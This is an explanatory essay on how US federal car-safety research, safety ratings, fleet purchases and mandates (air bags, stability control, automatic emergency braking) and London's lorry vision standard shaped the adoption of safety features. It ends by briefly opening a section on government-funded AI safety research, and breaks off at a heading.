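The US government buys few of the cars sold in the country, so it cannot change what carmakers build by adding a safeguard to its own orders. But it can require safeguards in all new cars through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In the 1970s NHTSA paid engineers to build complete experimental cars, partly to learn how much protection it could reasonably require. Some of these cars protected their front-seat occupants at speeds well above the legal test speed. The research was supposed to lead to new standards, not to the sale of these cars, but it stalled before that happened.

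### The heavy sedans

The Experimental Safety Vehicle programme grew out of the 1966 law that brought cars under federal safety regulation. According to *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (Rothberg, 1976), the programme aimed to show that much safer cars were feasible, interest the public in them, supply results for new standards and push the industry to do more of its own research. In 1970 and 1971 the Department of Transportation hired two firms from outside the car industry, Fairchild-Hiller and American Machine and Foundry, which competed for a follow-on contract. General Motors and Ford also built prototypes for one dollar each, so they presumably paid nearly all the cost themselves. This suggests that they wanted to influence what the regulators learned, but it does not suggest that they wanted to sell the result.

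All four prototypes met or exceeded the standards that NHTSA had issued or proposed by mid-1970. They were also very large. Jalopnik's *How The U.S. Government Killed The Safest Car Ever Built* says they each weighed more than 5,000 pounds, and *The United States Technical Presentation* (1973), a conference paper, called the General Motors car "seriously overweight". In June 1973, after spending $14.6 million, the department cancelled the next batch because Americans were turning to smaller cars.

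In *Improvements Needed in Planning and Using Motor Vehicle Safety Research* (1974), GAO, Congress's auditor, then reviewed what the money had produced. In Rothberg's summary, the programme's great failure was that NHTSA had not turned the results into standards. Its research staff had checked whether the prototypes met their specifications and refined those specifications for the next batch, but had not worked out which results could support a rule. NHTSA had no plan linking its research to particular standards, and many years passed between the end of a project and any standard based on it. The Air Force had a similar gap between the laboratory that developed collision avoidance and the offices that ran the fighters, but at NHTSA one small agency did both the research and the rule-making, and nobody had to buy anything.

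### Two cars for 1985

NHTSA started again in January 1974 with the Research Safety Vehicle programme. The agency wanted test data for the standards of the mid-1980s, and this time the car had to be light, economical and suitable for mass production. The work had four phases: defining the car, designing it, building it and having outsiders test it. Two contractors reached the last phase. Jalopnik puts the total cost at $30 million.

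Calspan, a research company in Buffalo, worked with Chrysler and started from an existing car, the French-built Simca 1308. Calspan's contract for the third phase alone was worth $7.16 million (Fabian, 1980, *Calspan/Chrysler Research Safety Vehicle Phase III Final Technical Report*). Minicars, a small Californian firm, designed a car from scratch. Because neither car was going on sale, both teams had much less money than a carmaker would spend on a new model. They spent most of it on crash protection and used existing parts elsewhere, such as the Fiat brakes and Honda engines that Minicars chose.

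The Calspan car had high-strength steel in critical places and door beams that locked into the frame in a side crash. An air bag protected the driver, and the front passenger had a motorised shoulder belt that inflated on impact. The front end was meant to crush in three zones. A soft bumper would protect pedestrians, a fairly weak section behind it would protect people in other cars, and a stiff section would absorb the rest of the energy in a severe crash.

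A simplified calculation shows why these aims conflict. A car that stops from speed v over a distance d has an average deceleration of

v² ÷ (2 × d)

A car that stops over one metre decelerates at an average of 9 g from 30 mph, the speed of the federal crash test, and 25 g from 50 mph. If the first 40 centimetres crush gently, at 10 g, to protect people outside the car, the remaining 60 centimetres must average about 36 g to stop it from 50 mph. Protecting people outside therefore makes the crash harsher for those inside, unless the designers make the front longer.

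Minicars used hollow sections of thin steel filled with rigid foam. In a crash, the sections folded like an accordion and resisted with nearly constant force, which makes good use of a short front end. Kossar's *Research Safety Vehicle Tests Show Promise* describes the design from the point of view of NHTSA's contract manager. The car had gull-wing doors and air bags for both front seats. Its side windows were fixed panes of laminated glass with a narrow sliding section for ventilation.

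One version of the Minicars car also had radar that applied the brakes if the driver did nothing to avoid a collision. In tests against a stationary target, the car stopped in time from 38.9 mph. From 46.1 and 50.5 mph it hit the target, but braking had removed at least half of its energy. Kossar wrote that the electronics had proved feasible but needed further development, miniaturisation and production engineering.

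### What the crash tests showed

The best evidence from outside the two design teams is a head-on crash test on 10 September 1980. Dynamic Science, a test laboratory in Phoenix under contract to NHTSA, crashed a Minicars car into a 1979 Dodge Challenger, with each car traveling at 43 mph. The cars weighed almost the same with dummies aboard. *Minicars Research Safety Vehicle to 1979 Dodge Challenger Crash Test Report* (Baczynski, Bjork and Davis, 1981) gives the readings from every dummy. The federal head injury score, which engineers calculate from the head's acceleration over time, must stay below 1,000. The Minicars driver and passenger scored 703 and 705. The Challenger's scored 1,690 and 3,630, although they wore seat belts and the Minicars dummies had only air bags.

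Deceleration in the two passenger compartments peaked at almost the same level, 37 to 39 g, so the difference in injuries came mainly from the air bags and from the Minicars cabin keeping its shape better. In the Challenger, the steering column moved towards the driver, whose head and chest struck the wheel.

| Car | Test | Speed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calspan | Front, into a fixed barrier | 43 and 44 mph | Cabin held, but equipment faults spoiled the test of the restraints | Fabian |
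| Calspan | Front, into a fixed barrier | 41 mph | Driver within injury limits except for a slightly high load on one thigh | Fabian |
| Calspan | Side, struck by another Calspan car | 39 mph | Within injury limits | Fabian |
| Calspan | Side, struck at an angle by a heavy Plymouth | 32 mph | Within injury limits | Fabian |
| Minicars | Front, into a fixed barrier | 50 mph | Front occupants protected | Kossar |
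| Minicars | Side, struck by a large car | 50 mph closing speed | Front occupant on the struck side protected | Kossar |
| Minicars | Head-on with a Dodge Challenger | 43 mph each | Within injury limits, but a door opened | Baczynski and colleagues |

The 50 mph results made the Minicars car famous, but they come from an article by the official who ran the contract, and the article gives no dummy readings for them. The laboratory's 43 mph test makes the results more believable but does not confirm them, because a 50 mph crash involves about a third more energy.

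Calspan missed its own 50 mph goal. Fabian reported that experimental cars had passed at that speed, but that the task was much harder in a near-production car that also had to protect pedestrians and other motorists. Fabian thought it "questionable" whether production cars could meet the goal even by the end of the 1980s. Contractors seldom volunteer such a pessimistic forecast about their own work, which makes it more credible than the praise elsewhere in the programme's reports. In a 1976 summary, *Research Safety Vehicle* (Struble, 1976), Minicars had already described its prototype as matching or beating the most advanced goals of a presidential task force in every category, while conceding that the car needed further refinement.

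### Reasons to hesitate

The Minicars car had no front seat belts. Kossar argued that it didn't need lap belts because, in a car with air bags, they mainly keep people inside during side crashes and rollovers, and the fixed windows would do that. But the windows can't keep people inside if a door opens. In the crash with the Challenger, a fabrication defect caused five rivets on the passenger's door latch to give way. The door opened and the dummy's hand went outside the car, which violated a federal requirement. If the car had then rolled over, an unbelted passenger could have fallen out.

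Don Friedman, who managed the project for Minicars, told Jalopnik that only 13 per cent of Americans were using seat belts in 1980. That was a good reason to test the air bags on unbelted dummies, but belts would still have helped the people who wore them.

The faulty rivets also show how little anyone knew about building the car in quantity. Better inspection could have caught the defect, but a factory would have had to inspect hundreds of thousands of cars that carefully. Calspan's design used more conventional methods, and Chrysler had planned it around existing factories. Even so, its crush zones needed such careful tuning that a small fault in one part could disrupt the whole system. Fabian expected manufacturers to spend more on inspection and quality control than they did on ordinary cars.

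The cost was uncertain too. In the Minicars final report, Ausherman, Syson and colleagues (1981) wrote that the programme produced safer designs "at affordable cost", but this was a contractor's judgement. Chrysler estimated that the Calspan car, if produced at 300,000 a year, would retail for $1,795 more in 1979 dollars than a similar car meeting US standards. Chrysler thought this estimate might be somewhat optimistic.

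About 60 per cent of the extra cost came from front restraints, anti-lock brakes and run-flat tyres. Chrysler would have had to buy these from suppliers, who based their prices on guesses about sales volume. A mandate would have given the suppliers a large market and probably lowered their prices, but without a mandate NHTSA had no reliable price to justify one.

NHTSA officials claimed that the Minicars technology could save thousands of lives a year. As a rough check, suppose carmakers had sold ten million cars a year with safety features at Calspan's price, and the features eventually saved 5,000 lives a year. They would have cost $18 billion a year, or $3.6 million per life saved, in 1979 dollars. That is about $16 million per life today, more than the $10 million used in the Humvee calculation. If the features saved 10,000 lives a year, the cost would drop to about $8 million per life,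 and they would look worthwhile even before counting injuries.

NHTSA could have required only some of the features. The reinforced body, soft bumpers, interior padding, rear belts and some smaller items together added only $518 to the price. A standard covering them would have been much easier to justify, though it would have left out the air bag. The auditors had found in 1974 that the agency had not worked out which features deserved their own rule.

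### The tour and the end of the programme

In 1979 NHTSA began showing the Minicars car at motor shows and county fairs, hoping to persuade carmakers that safety would sell. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety helped with a television advertisement in which the actor Lorne Greene called it the safest car ever created and said viewers couldn't buy it. He asked them to call NHTSA if they approved, and about 10,000 did. Because the calls were free, they showed interest in the idea but were poor evidence that anyone would have paid another $1,795.

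Joan Claybrook, who headed NHTSA, wanted to go on to a new generation of 2,000-pound cars that could pass a set of crash tests at 40 mph. In January 1981 the new Reagan administration stopped the work and withdrew the advertisement. Most of the original plan was complete by then. Calspan had delivered its last car in May 1979, and outside testing was well advanced. The Minicars final report still came out in September 1981. The decision mainly ended the next generation of cars, the campaign to win public support, and any immediate prospect that NHTSA would use the results to set tougher standards.

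NHTSA destroyed the best of the remaining cars ten years later. *Destruction of the Research Safety Vehicle (RSV)*, by the campaign group Center for Auto Safety, alleges that officials wanted to destroy evidence that small, economical cars could be safe. The department had come out against stricter fuel economy rules in September 1990, citing the dangers of small cars, and an NHTSA official authorised the crash tests the next month. The timing fits the allegation but doesn't prove it. Jerry Curry, then head of NHTSA, said the cars were obsolete and that anyone who could learn from them already had.

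The campaigners also call the tests unscientific, which is fair for the Minicars show car but wrong for the Calspan car. NHTSA ran the Minicars car into a barrier at 50 mph on 1 July 1991 with no dummies inside and its air bags switched off. Four weeks earlier, the agency's test centre in Ohio had used the Calspan car to evaluate a new side-impact dummy. *Evaluation of the Biosid Dummy* (Sankey, 1991) records that this test put instrumented dummies in two seats and followed the conditions of the federal side-impact standard, but at a higher speed.

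Destroying the cars had little effect on whether carmakers adopted their features, because the main results had been in published reports for a decade. It prevented engineers from testing those cars again with newer methods. Two incomplete Minicars cars survived in the company's workshop, and a private buyer acquired them in 1996.

### What later cars have in common with them

Air bags, anti-lock brakes and automatic emergency braking all became common in later cars, but that does not show that carmakers got them from the programme. General Motors had sold about 12,000 cars with air bags by 1976, before either contractor had finished its final cars. Anti-lock brakes and air bags first became standard on European models, according to Jalopnik, and a Japanese carmaker introduced the first crash-sensing brakes in 2003.

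The Japan Automobile Research Institute tested several Minicars cars in 1980 under an agreement between the two governments, so Japanese engineers had a chance to study them. But the *Report on Minicars RSV Tests* lists crash, handling, ordinary braking and visibility tests, and does not mention the radar.

Kossar wrote that Calspan's technical papers had "guided the automotive industry", but did not name a carmaker or a feature. Friedman, who had more reason than most to claim credit, told Jalopnik, "I don't think that RSV had much influence in its time." Neither Kossar, Friedman nor the Center for Auto Safety names a standard that NHTSA based on the results. The programme may still have influenced individual engineers or officials without leaving a record.

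Nobody could have put the whole Minicars car into production in 1981, because it was not ready. Its cheaper structural features had done well in tests and used familiar materials, but manufacturers did not adopt them because no rule required it.

### Radio warnings between cars

A car with vehicle-to-vehicle communication broadcasts its position, speed and direction several times a second. Other cars can use the signal to warn their drivers of a collision, even when a building or a lorry blocks the view. The system works only if both cars have compatible radios. If a share p of cars have them and cars meet at random, it covers p² of encounters, which is 1 per cent when 10 per cent of cars have radios and 25 per cent when half do.

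The first people to buy a radio would therefore get almost nothing for their money. In the supplier's condition, w would be close to zero until most other cars had a radio. Ordinary demand is unlikely to start the adoption of such a safeguard, however well it works in a trial.

The Federal Communications Commission set aside a band of radio spectrum for road safety in 1999. In 2012 the Department of Transportation and the University of Michigan began Safety Pilot, a trial of radios that let vehicles communicate, with nearly 3,000 vehicles in Ann Arbor. NHTSA proposed requiring the radios in new cars and light trucks in January 2017 but did not finalize the rule. Meanwhile, part of the industry came to prefer a newer, incompatible radio based on mobile phone technology.

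In November 2020 the commission gave more than half of the band to Wi-Fi and similar uses and reserved the rest for the newer radio, noting that the original technology had barely spread in two decades. A mandate soon after the trial would probably have settled the choice of radio and put the band to use. Without one, the industry lost its common technical standard as well, and the type of radio in the Ann Arbor cars had no prospect of adoption in the United States.

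### Sensors for drunk driving

The Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS) is a research programme that NHTSA and a coalition of carmakers have funded since 2008. It has developed a sensor that measures alcohol in the driver's breath without a mouthpiece, and another that shines infrared light into a fingertip. Either could keep a car from moving if the driver is over the limit.

Private demand for a sensor that stops drunk people from driving is weak for a different reason. The drivers most likely to cause a drunk-driving crash are among the least likely to pay for one, and much of the harm is to other people. A parent or fleet operator might want the sensor, but only a mandate would put it in most drunk drivers' cars.

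In November 2021, Congress gave NHTSA three years to issue a standard requiring new passenger vehicles to have technology that prevents impaired driving. The law did not specify the DADSS alcohol sensors, so a system that detects impairment from the way a person drives could also qualify. If NHTSA could not meet the deadline, it had to explain why to Congress. At the start of 2024, the agency was still asking the public for information about the available technology, and the deadline passed that November without a standard.

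Technical readiness is a stronger explanation here than for the radios. Suppose Americans start 500 million car journeys a day and an alcohol sensor wrongly stops one sober driver in 100,000. It would strand 5,000 people every day, some of them on their way to a hospital. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more drunk people drive.

In the early 1970s NHTSA required an interlock that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement in 1974, as Rothberg recounts. The interlock annoyed people even when it worked as intended, but an alcohol sensor would rarely trouble a sober driver if it were accurate enough. NHTSA therefore has good reason to insist on very low error rates before it makes the sensor compulsory.

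## How rules, ratings and fleet purchases put safety features in cars

When the Reagan administration ended the Research Safety Vehicle programme in 1981, nobody in the United States could buy a new car with an air bag. By the 1995 model year, 99.5 per cent of new cars had one. The law now requires air bags, stability control and many other safeguards, but carmakers often started fitting a safeguard before any rule applied to it. Customers, insurers and government purchasers each helped bring this about.

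### Air bags and the rule that kept disappearing

General Motors had tried to sell air bags when no rule required them. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a review for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) counted 10,281 large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles that the public bought with optional air bags in the 1974 and 1975 model years. No carmaker offered air bags for the next eight model years. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, and concluded that fears and doubts had let people dismiss the air bag as not worth its price. The consultants wrote the study to support NHTSA's new effort to promote air bags, so they had reason to look for problems that better marketing could solve.

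Few Americans fastened their seat belts, so NHTSA had sought since 1970 to require automatic restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. Either an air bag or a belt that wraps itself around the occupant when the door closes would satisfy the rule. The first deadline was January 1972, and the government postponed or cancelled it several times. By 1979 the government planned to require automatic restraints in all new cars built after 1 September 1983, according to GAO's *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979).

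In October 1981 NHTSA withdrew its rule requiring automatic belts or air bags. It argued that most carmakers would fit automatic belts and that people would unhook them. State Farm and other insurers, which pay for many crash injuries, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the withdrawal was unlawful. The Court said that if people would unhook the belts, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring air bags.

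In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued a new rule that applied to a growing share of cars from September 1986 and to all new cars by the 1990 model year. The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws that met federal conditions by April 1989, so carmakers campaigned for belt laws. By 1987, 29 states had them in force. Too few of these laws met the conditions, so the rule survived, but belt use rose from 14 per cent in 1984 to 42 per cent in 1987. The industry's attempt to escape the rule therefore saved many lives, since a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death in a car by about 45 per cent.

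### Five thousand Ford Tempos

While there was no rule, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, asked for bids on 5,000 cars with driver-side air bags. Only Ford bid. NHTSA paid the extra cost, an estimated $1,050 per car, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). That comes to about $5.3 million. Because NHTSA paid, GSA did not have to give up anything else to get the air bags.

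At the handover in February 1985, Dole said the government hoped to "encourage manufacturers to make this technology available in the marketplace" and to persuade companies to buy similar fleets (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985). GAO said the fleet was too small to measure how many lives air bags would save, but could show whether the industry could produce them, how reliable they were and whether drivers would accept them.

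The bags proved reliable. By March 1989 the Tempos had covered about 250 million miles, and NHTSA had also fitted air bags to 539 police cars. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) records 167 crashes in which a bag inflated. No occupant had an injury worse than "serious", the third of six grades. Two bags went off in parked, empty cars, and engineers changed both designs. In 1987 GSA bought another 1,500 Tempos for $12 million, or $8,000 per car (*Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*, Los Angeles Times, 1987).

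Campaigners for air bags said the order started the competition that brought air bags to ordinary customers. There is some truth in this. Ford adapted parts from a 1981 experimental programme to fit a small production car, according to *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a technical paper on the design. It then offered the system to commercial fleets, and several insurers bought some.

But the share of new cars with air bags was still only 1.2 per cent in 1988. In the first two years of Dole's rule, more than 90 per cent of the cars that complied did so with automatic belts. The public turned out to prefer air bags. In mid-1988 Chrysler announced that it would switch and made driver air bags standard on six car lines, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). NHTSA made the switch easier by exempting the front passenger seat until September 1993 in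 any car with a driver air bag.

Mercedes was selling air bags in the United States by the 1985 model year without a government order, so the technology would have been available anyway. The Tempos probably helped to settle doubts about reliability and gave one American carmaker early practice. But without the rule, the Tempo order might well have ended as General Motors' attempt did, with a few thousand cars and no successor. Under the rule, Chrysler had to fit its 1990 models with either air bags or a belt that customers disliked.

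In 1991 Congress required air bags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 model year. A third of new cars already had one for the driver, but fewer than 1 per cent had one for the passenger. By 1995, 89 per cent had both.

### What air bags achieved

NHTSA mandated air bags before it had much evidence from real crashes, and its forecasts were far too high. In 1977 it predicted they would cut deaths by 40 per cent, and in 1984 it halved that figure. The measured reduction for drivers is 12 per cent.

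Kahane's figure comes partly from comparing two people in the same car. Some models had an air bag for the driver but none for the passenger. In fatal crashes of cars with no air bags, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 front passengers died, a ratio of 0.932. With an air bag on the driver's side only, the numbers were 3,654 and 4,420, a ratio of 0.827. Both people were in the same crash, so its severity largely cancels out, and the ratio fell by

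1 − 0.827 ÷ 0.932 = 0.11

A second method, which compares frontal crashes with other kinds, gives 13 per cent. The early forecasts assumed that air bags would prevent almost every death in frontal crashes at up to 35 mph. But many people died because they hit the side of the car, were thrown out or had the cabin collapse on them.

In 1979 GAO warned that an inflating air bag might injure someone sitting too close. By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that air bags had killed 191 infants and children and 92 adult drivers in fairly slow crashes. The original test used unbelted dummies, so carmakers had to fit bags forceful enough to endanger some occupants. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a different test, and carmakers fitted gentler bags that reduced deaths among infants and children by 83 per cent without reducing the protection of belted drivers.

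The price fell as production grew. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992) reports that NHTSA estimated the cost of a driver air bag at $220, while the industry estimated about $500. Even the higher estimate was less than half of what NHTSA had paid for each Tempo.

### Stability control

Evidence that stability control worked came before the rule requiring it. Mercedes introduced the system on expensive cars in the 1997 model year, and other luxury makers followed. NHTSA compared the last models without the system with the first ones that had it, and published its first results in 2004. The results were strong enough for the agency to propose a standard in 2006 and issue it in April 2007. The standard required the system on 55 per cent of new light vehicles in model year 2009 and on all of them by 2012.

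The final figures justify the rule. Stability control cut fatal crashes that began with a rollover by 60 per cent in cars and 74 per cent in pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles. It cut other fatal single-vehicle crashes by 31 and 45 per cent respectively. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports NHTSA's estimate that the system had saved almost 6,200 lives by 2012. It was also cheap to add. In 2007 NHTSA put its cost at $111 for a vehicle that already had anti-lock brakes, which share parts with it, and $479 for one that did not.

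Kahane's figures for new cars show how differently the two safeguards spread.

| Years after the rule | Air bags (rule of 1984) | Stability control (rule of 2007) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 100% |
| 6 | 26% | 100% |
| 8 | 51% | 100% |
| 11 | 99.5% | 100% |

Stability control was already spreading when NHTSA issued the rule. A fifth of new cars had it, as did over half of new pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles, which roll over more easily. The rule probably increased adoption most among inexpensive cars. The share of all new cars with the system doubled between the 2009 and 2010 model years, and by 2010 or 2011 the system was standard on most inexpensive ones. Army vehicles were exempt, so the Humvee did not get stability control until 2018.

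Carmakers that fitted stability control before the deadline may still have done so because of the rule. They design a model years before they sell it, so a company that saw the 2006 proposal had good reason to include stability control in its next design. But the proposal can't easily explain the growth before 2006, most of which probably came from customer demand and safety ratings.

### Ratings, and features that needed no rule

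NHTSA has published crash test results for new cars since 1979. It runs the frontal test at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legally required test was at the time, and carmakers don't have to do well in it. Even so, the share of new cars with improvements related to this test rose from 24 per cent in the 1982 model year to 97 per cent in 1986, according to Kahane. An earlier NHTSA study found that in head-on collisions where both drivers wore belts, the driver of the car with the better score was 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die.

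The ratings gave buyers a way to tell a good product from a bad one, which the market for safeguards usually lacks. From 2001 NHTSA also told car buyers which models had stability control. David Ward, the head of Global NCAP, credits the fall in deaths to both "regulatory push" and "demand pull". His organisation promotes crash ratings worldwide, so he has an interest in crediting them, but the improvements of the 1980s support his point about demand because no rule required them.

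Demand can also spread features that do little for safety. Almost all new cars have a heated rear window because customers like being able to see out on a frosty morning. No standard requires one, and NHTSA could not find that it prevents crashes.

General Motors fitted daytime running lights to all its vehicles by 1997, and in 2001 it asked NHTSA to make every other carmaker do the same. NHTSA studied crash records from nine states and found that the lights reduced daytime collisions between two vehicles by 0.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It refused the request in 2009. A company that has already paid for a safety feature benefits from a rule that makes its competitors add it too, so NHTSA was right to ask for evidence first.

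Ratings are weaker for features that protect people other than the customer. NHTSA published its first pedestrian protection results in 2026, 47 years after its first crash ratings for people inside the car. *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from ten carmakers met the criteria.

### Emergency braking: the promise and the rule

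Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to detect an obstacle and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all the cars in the United States promised NHTSA and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that they would make it standard. NHTSA said the promise would put the feature in cars three years sooner than a rule could.

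Most of the carmakers met their pledge to fit automatic braking to 95 per cent of their light vehicles by September 2022, and all 20 had reached that share by the end of 2023. The institute gave them another reason to comply by making automatic braking a condition of its best safety award. In its studies, the systems cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by about half.

But the target was easy to meet. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a much stricter standard, as *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains.

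| | Commitment of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The 20 carmakers that signed | All makers of new cars and light trucks |
| Stopping for a vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid any contact at up to 62 mph |
| Highest speed at which the brakes must act | 25 mph | 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detection by day and night, with braking at up to 45 mph |
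| Deadline | September 2022 for most vehicles | September 2029 for most makers |

A car could meet the commitment even if it hit a stationary vehicle at 15 mph and didn't respond to pedestrians. The institute found that systems with pedestrian detection cut collisions with people on foot by about a quarter, but made no difference in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths occur. The voluntary commitment put the equipment in nearly every car, and the rule is meant to make it work well.

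### Three objections from the carmakers

In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. In November, the agency clarified the rules on warning signals, corrected a mistake in one pedestrian test and denied the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The alliance sued in January 2025.

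In its lawsuit, the auto industry group calls the automatic emergency braking rule "practically impossible with available technology" (Carrier Management, 2025). NHTSA had already tested cars on sale before the suit, and one of them, a Toyota Corolla, avoided the vehicle ahead in every test the rule requires. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* adds that carmakers had five years to bring weaker systems up to the standard. The Corolla's result shows that the standard can be met, but not that a carmaker can guarantee the same result for every vehicle from a small saloon to a heavy pickup, and carmakers would have to recall vehicles that failed.

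The carmakers also fear that cars will brake for no good reason, and a simplified calculation shows why this problem gets worse with speed. A car that brakes at 0.8 g needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 49 metres from 62 mph, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. A driver who steers around the obstacle instead needs about 0.9 seconds to move two metres sideways, which takes 10 metres of road at 25 mph and 25 metres at 62 mph. At 62 mph, then, a car has to start braking while the driver could still steer around the obstacle if it is to stop in time.

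At the lower speed, the car can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear and still stop in time. At 62 mph it has to start braking 24 metres before the driver's last chance to steer, so it will sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes. The designers of the F-16's collision avoidance software could avoid most such conflicts by having it wait until an alert pilot would already have acted, but a car that must stop from 62 mph by braking alone cannot wait that long.

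NHTSA responded by including two tests for false alarms, in which a car must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when it passes between two parked vehicles. These rule out some crude errors, but neither involves a driver who is about to steer away. The carmakers' concern is about safety as well as annoyance, because a driver behind may run into a car that brakes unexpectedly.

NHTSA and the industry disagree widely about the rule's cost. NHTSA estimated an average of $23 per vehicle, because it expected nearly all new cars to have the necessary sensors already and to need mainly better software. The industry's estimates ranged from several hundred to several thousand dollars. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. At $10 million per life, the value used in the earlier Humvee calculation, that is worth $3.6 billion, or about $240 for each of the roughly 15 million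 light vehicles sold annually. Including the 24,000 injuries prevented would raise the figure. The rule is therefore very good value if NHTSA is right about the cost, and poor value if the cost is at the top of the industry's range. The industry's estimate for air bags was also higher than NHTSA's, at more than twice as much, but that gap was far smaller than this one.

### The deadline moves

The court put the lawsuit on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency completes the change.

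In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, agency head Jonathan Morrison said, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and on whether the rule is practicable, which suggests that the rule's requirements could change as well as its deadline.

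The tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because a carmaker had no duty to meet the standard in 2025 and little to gain by paying to meet it four years early. The results show how much work the industry still has to do, but not how quickly it could do that work if required.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group points out that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The comparison is fair on what is technically possible, but it is a poor guide to the price because driverless cars usually carry many more sensors than a family car.

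### Lorries in London

A lorry driver in a high cab may be unable to see a cyclist beside the front wheel. The blind spot does not endanger the driver, and the operator bears only part of the loss when the lorry kills someone. Operators therefore had little reason to pay more for a cab with a better view.

American regulators had already dealt with a similar hazard, in which drivers often failed to see heavy trailers at night until it was too late to stop. After a road trial of about 1,900 trailers with reflective tape, NHTSA required the tape on new trailers from December 1993. A separate federal rule made owners add it to older ones by June 2001. Few safety rules apply to vehicles already on the road, but tape is cheap and easy to stick on. It reduced collisions in the dark with the sides and backs of trailers by 29 per cent, more than NHTSA had predicted.

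London can decide which lorries may use its streets, though it cannot set design standards for them. Its Direct Vision Standard rates each lorry over 12 tonnes from zero to five stars by how much the driver can see directly through the windows. Operators need a free permit for each lorry and face a fine of up to £550 if they drive one without it. From March 2021 the minimum was one star, according to Road Safety GB's *HGV safety scheme protecting vulnerable road users in London*, though a lorry with no stars could qualify if its operator added equipment such as cameras and sensors. In October 2024 the city raised the minimum to three stars or a more advanced set of equipment, as set out in Transport for London's *World-leading Direct Vision Standard for HGVs strengthened in the capital* (2024).

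Within three months of the first deadline, the number of lorries with added safety equipment had more than doubled to about 70,000, according to Transport for London's *Three months of TfL’s world-first Direct Vision Standard* (2021). Operators could respond this quickly because they were allowed to retrofit their lorries. This also let many keep cabs with a poor view, so the first result was more cameras and alarms rather than bigger windows.

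Transport for London's *Pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist deaths, and serious injuries in collisions with HGVs* (2025) gives the casualties in collisions with these lorries.

| Period | Killed | Seriously injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019, yearly average | 17 | 54 | 71 |
| 2022 | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| 2023 | 11 | 38 | 49 |
| 2024 | 11 | 24 | 35 |

The city's headline figure of a 50 per cent fall compares the best year with the earlier average. Over all three years the fall is 38 per cent, still much larger than the 4.5 per cent across London's whole road network. Deaths fell from about 51 in three years to 32, a drop that would be unusual by chance alone. But the lorry scheme came with more police enforcement and driver education, and the city was also rebuilding dangerous junctions, so the permits may explain only part of the fall. The three-star minimum cannot explain much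 of it, because it applied for only the last two months of 2024.

Some earlier claims were too optimistic. In October 2024, Transport for London said deaths in 2023 were 62 per cent below the 2017 to 2019 average. A year later, it put the fall at 37 per cent.

London regulates buses and also buys bus services from private companies. Its contracts require new buses to meet a Bus Safety Standard, which includes a device that keeps the bus within the speed limit. By November 2025 nearly a quarter of London's buses met the standard, and the city had arranged to retrofit the standard's main features to another 35 per cent. Such contract requirements work more slowly than the lorry permit when they cover only new vehicles, and they do not affect buses that other cities buy.

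The lorry standard did reach other customers, because London worked with manufacturers and the European Union then adopted its own rule on direct vision. That rule, which manufacturers can't meet by adding cameras to an old cab, has applied to new lorry designs since January 2026 and will cover every new lorry sold in the EU from 2029.

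## What became of AI safety research paid for by governments

Fighter jets and Humvees stay in service for decades, so a safeguard that arrives ten years late can still protect them. AI models change much faster, and researchers may start a tool for one kind of model and finish it when companies are selling another. The large AI companies also sell mainly to businesses and the public, so a government research agency has little influence over what they build.

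Public evidence of what happened to the results is patchy. AI companies do not have to name the tools they use on their models, and intelligence agencies usually won't, so a tool with no known user may still be in use.

### Explanations for the people who use AI

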